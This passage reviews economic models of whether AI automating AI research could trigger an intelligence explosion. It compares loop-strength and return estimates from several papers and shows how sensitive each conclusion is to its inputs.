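The paper also suggests estimating the response by multiplying the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems by a measure of how well better models can substitute for more copies of a model. It gives a range of 0.15 to 0.3 for that measure on the ECI scale. At 0.3, running AI systems would have to take up about half of research spending to reach the 15% threshold, while at 0.15 even the entire budget would fall just short. The range comes from old estimates for different tasks, so it can't rule out acceleration, but it shows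 how uncertain the middle of the chain is.

### How an error in the slope changes the verdict

Because the condition is a product of elasticities, a 20% error in one changes the result by 20% if the others stay the same. But here a lower compute slope also raises the return to research, because compute then explains less of past progress and algorithms must have improved faster.

The figure of 6.5 comes from a regression of ECI scores on compute alone, so it is probably too high. The table uses lower values and keeps the productivity estimate at 0.087 per point. The last two columns show the return to research, recalculated from a capability trend of 15 points a year, fivefold compute growth and a threefold yearly rise in research effort.

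| k | Loop strength, return fixed at 1 | Return that fits past progress | Loop strength with that return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 0.29 | 2.7 | 0.76 |
| 5.5 | 0.48 | 1.0 | 0.49 |
| 6.5 | 0.56 | 0.6 | 0.36 |

A lower slope k makes the loop look weaker if the return stays at 1, but stronger if the return has to match past progress. A sensitivity analysis that changed k alone would therefore get the direction of the effect wrong.

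All the values are below 1, so the paper's conclusion about the present still holds after this change, but it might not hold for long. If each point of capability added twice as much research effort, the loop strength in the last column would be about 1.5 at a slope of 3.3 and 0.7 at a slope of 6.5. The same evidence about productivity would then support opposite conclusions, depending on a slope that the yearly series can't determine.

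The growth of research effort is uncertain too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites OpenAI's report that the share of research compute used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. If that made total research effort grow much faster than threefold a year, the return to research would be lower unless algorithmic progress had also sped up. OpenAI's spending shares would help settle this, but they aren't public.

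### Pooling estimates of efficiency

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* replaces the single product with two conditions. Capability must improve fast enough to keep expanding the share of research tasks that AI can do, because tasks that still require humans would otherwise hold up research. Efficiency, the research output from each unit of compute on those tasks, must also improve fast enough, because a fixed supply of compute has to cover more and more tasks as capability improves.

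For each condition, the paper calculates a return that must exceed 1. The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. The paper gives half the weight to an estimate based on the prices of using open models, because the relevant compute is what runs AI researchers. It splits the other half equally among three estimates from training.

| Estimate | Rate per year, in logs | Factor per year | Weight |
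|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed science-test score, adjusted for cheaper hardware | 1.17 | 3.2 | 1/2 |
| Training compute for language models, 2012–2023 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 1/6 |
| Training compute for image classification | 0.92 | 2.5 | 1/6 |
| Language-model gains that don't depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 0.09 | 1.1 | 1/6 |
| Weighted average | 0.92 | 2.5 | |

Research staff grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.86, so the efficiency return is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, which is just above the threshold. With equal weights for the four estimates, the return would be 0.92, below the threshold. With the price-based estimate alone, it would be 1.36. The weights are a judgement about which evidence is relevant, and here they determine whether the central estimate is above the threshold.

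The pool also mixes definitions. The rates of 0.99 and 0.09 describe language models over the same years, but one includes gains that grow with scale and the other excludes them. Their average measures neither kind of progress, though it may still be a sensible compromise for someone who doesn't know which definition is appropriate.

The capability return is 3.45, well above the threshold. To calculate it, the paper combines growth in the time horizon with the distribution of task lengths and estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that previously only humans could do. It then counts only the share of horizon growth due to algorithms, which it puts at 46% using Whitfill and colleagues' 3.5x estimate.

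Their interval of 1.9x to 37x implies a share between 31% and 71%. With the other inputs unchanged, the capability return would range from 2.3 to 5.3. A very uncertain input can therefore leave a conclusion unchanged if the estimate is far from the threshold that would reverse it. The efficiency return is very close to its threshold, so a much smaller error can reverse that result.

The paper varies all its inputs together in 200,000 simulated draws. The 95% interval is 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency return and 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability return. Both conditions hold in 49% of draws. The paper warns that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the draws depend on the chosen model and input ranges. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the variance in the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

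The slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues forecast depends on limited compute for experiments. This model leaves out that limit, so the two forecasts rest on different assumptions, even though one uses a number from the other.

### How much strength is missing

Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now to sustain itself, which puts its present strength at roughly 0.1 to 0.2 of the threshold.

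| Source | What it estimates | Central result | Distance from the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naam | Present strength of the loop | 0.1 to 0.2 | Needs to be 5 to 10 times as strong |
| *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | Average strength over recent models | 0.56 | Needs to be about 1.8 times as strong |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | The lower of the two returns as automation continues | 1.07 | Just above it, with an interval from 0.44 to 2.21 |

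The last result isn't directly comparable with the other two because it concerns the conditions that eventually determine whether progress accelerates as AI takes over more research. A loop could be weak now, while people still do much of the work, and meet those conditions later.

Much of the difference between the other estimates can come from how one measures research effort. Naam cites OpenAI figures showing that tokens used per researcher rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose to only 1.6 times their 2025 level. He considers experiments closer to useful output, but not a direct measure of progress. Replacing the fourfold productivity gain with a factor of 1.6 over the same 16 ECI points lowers the loop strength from 0.56 to 0.19. The loop would then have to be about five times as strong, at the lower end of Naam's range.

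Neither measure is satisfactory. Self-reported productivity has the same drawback as the polls at Anthropic, since individual gains may not speed up the whole company equally. A count of experiments gives a useless experiment the same weight as a well-chosen one, and part of the increase could come from having more compute. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* describes another estimate, from which Garicano and Imas conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That would lower the return to research and weaken the loop further.

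Even a loop that passes the threshold needn't lead to an explosion within a few months. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, AI technology would reach infinity in a finite time once the loop passes the threshold, but this result follows from the form of the model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that such growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that progress can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity in a finite time. The pace also depends on how long each turn of the loop takes, including the time to train a new model and put it to work on the next one.
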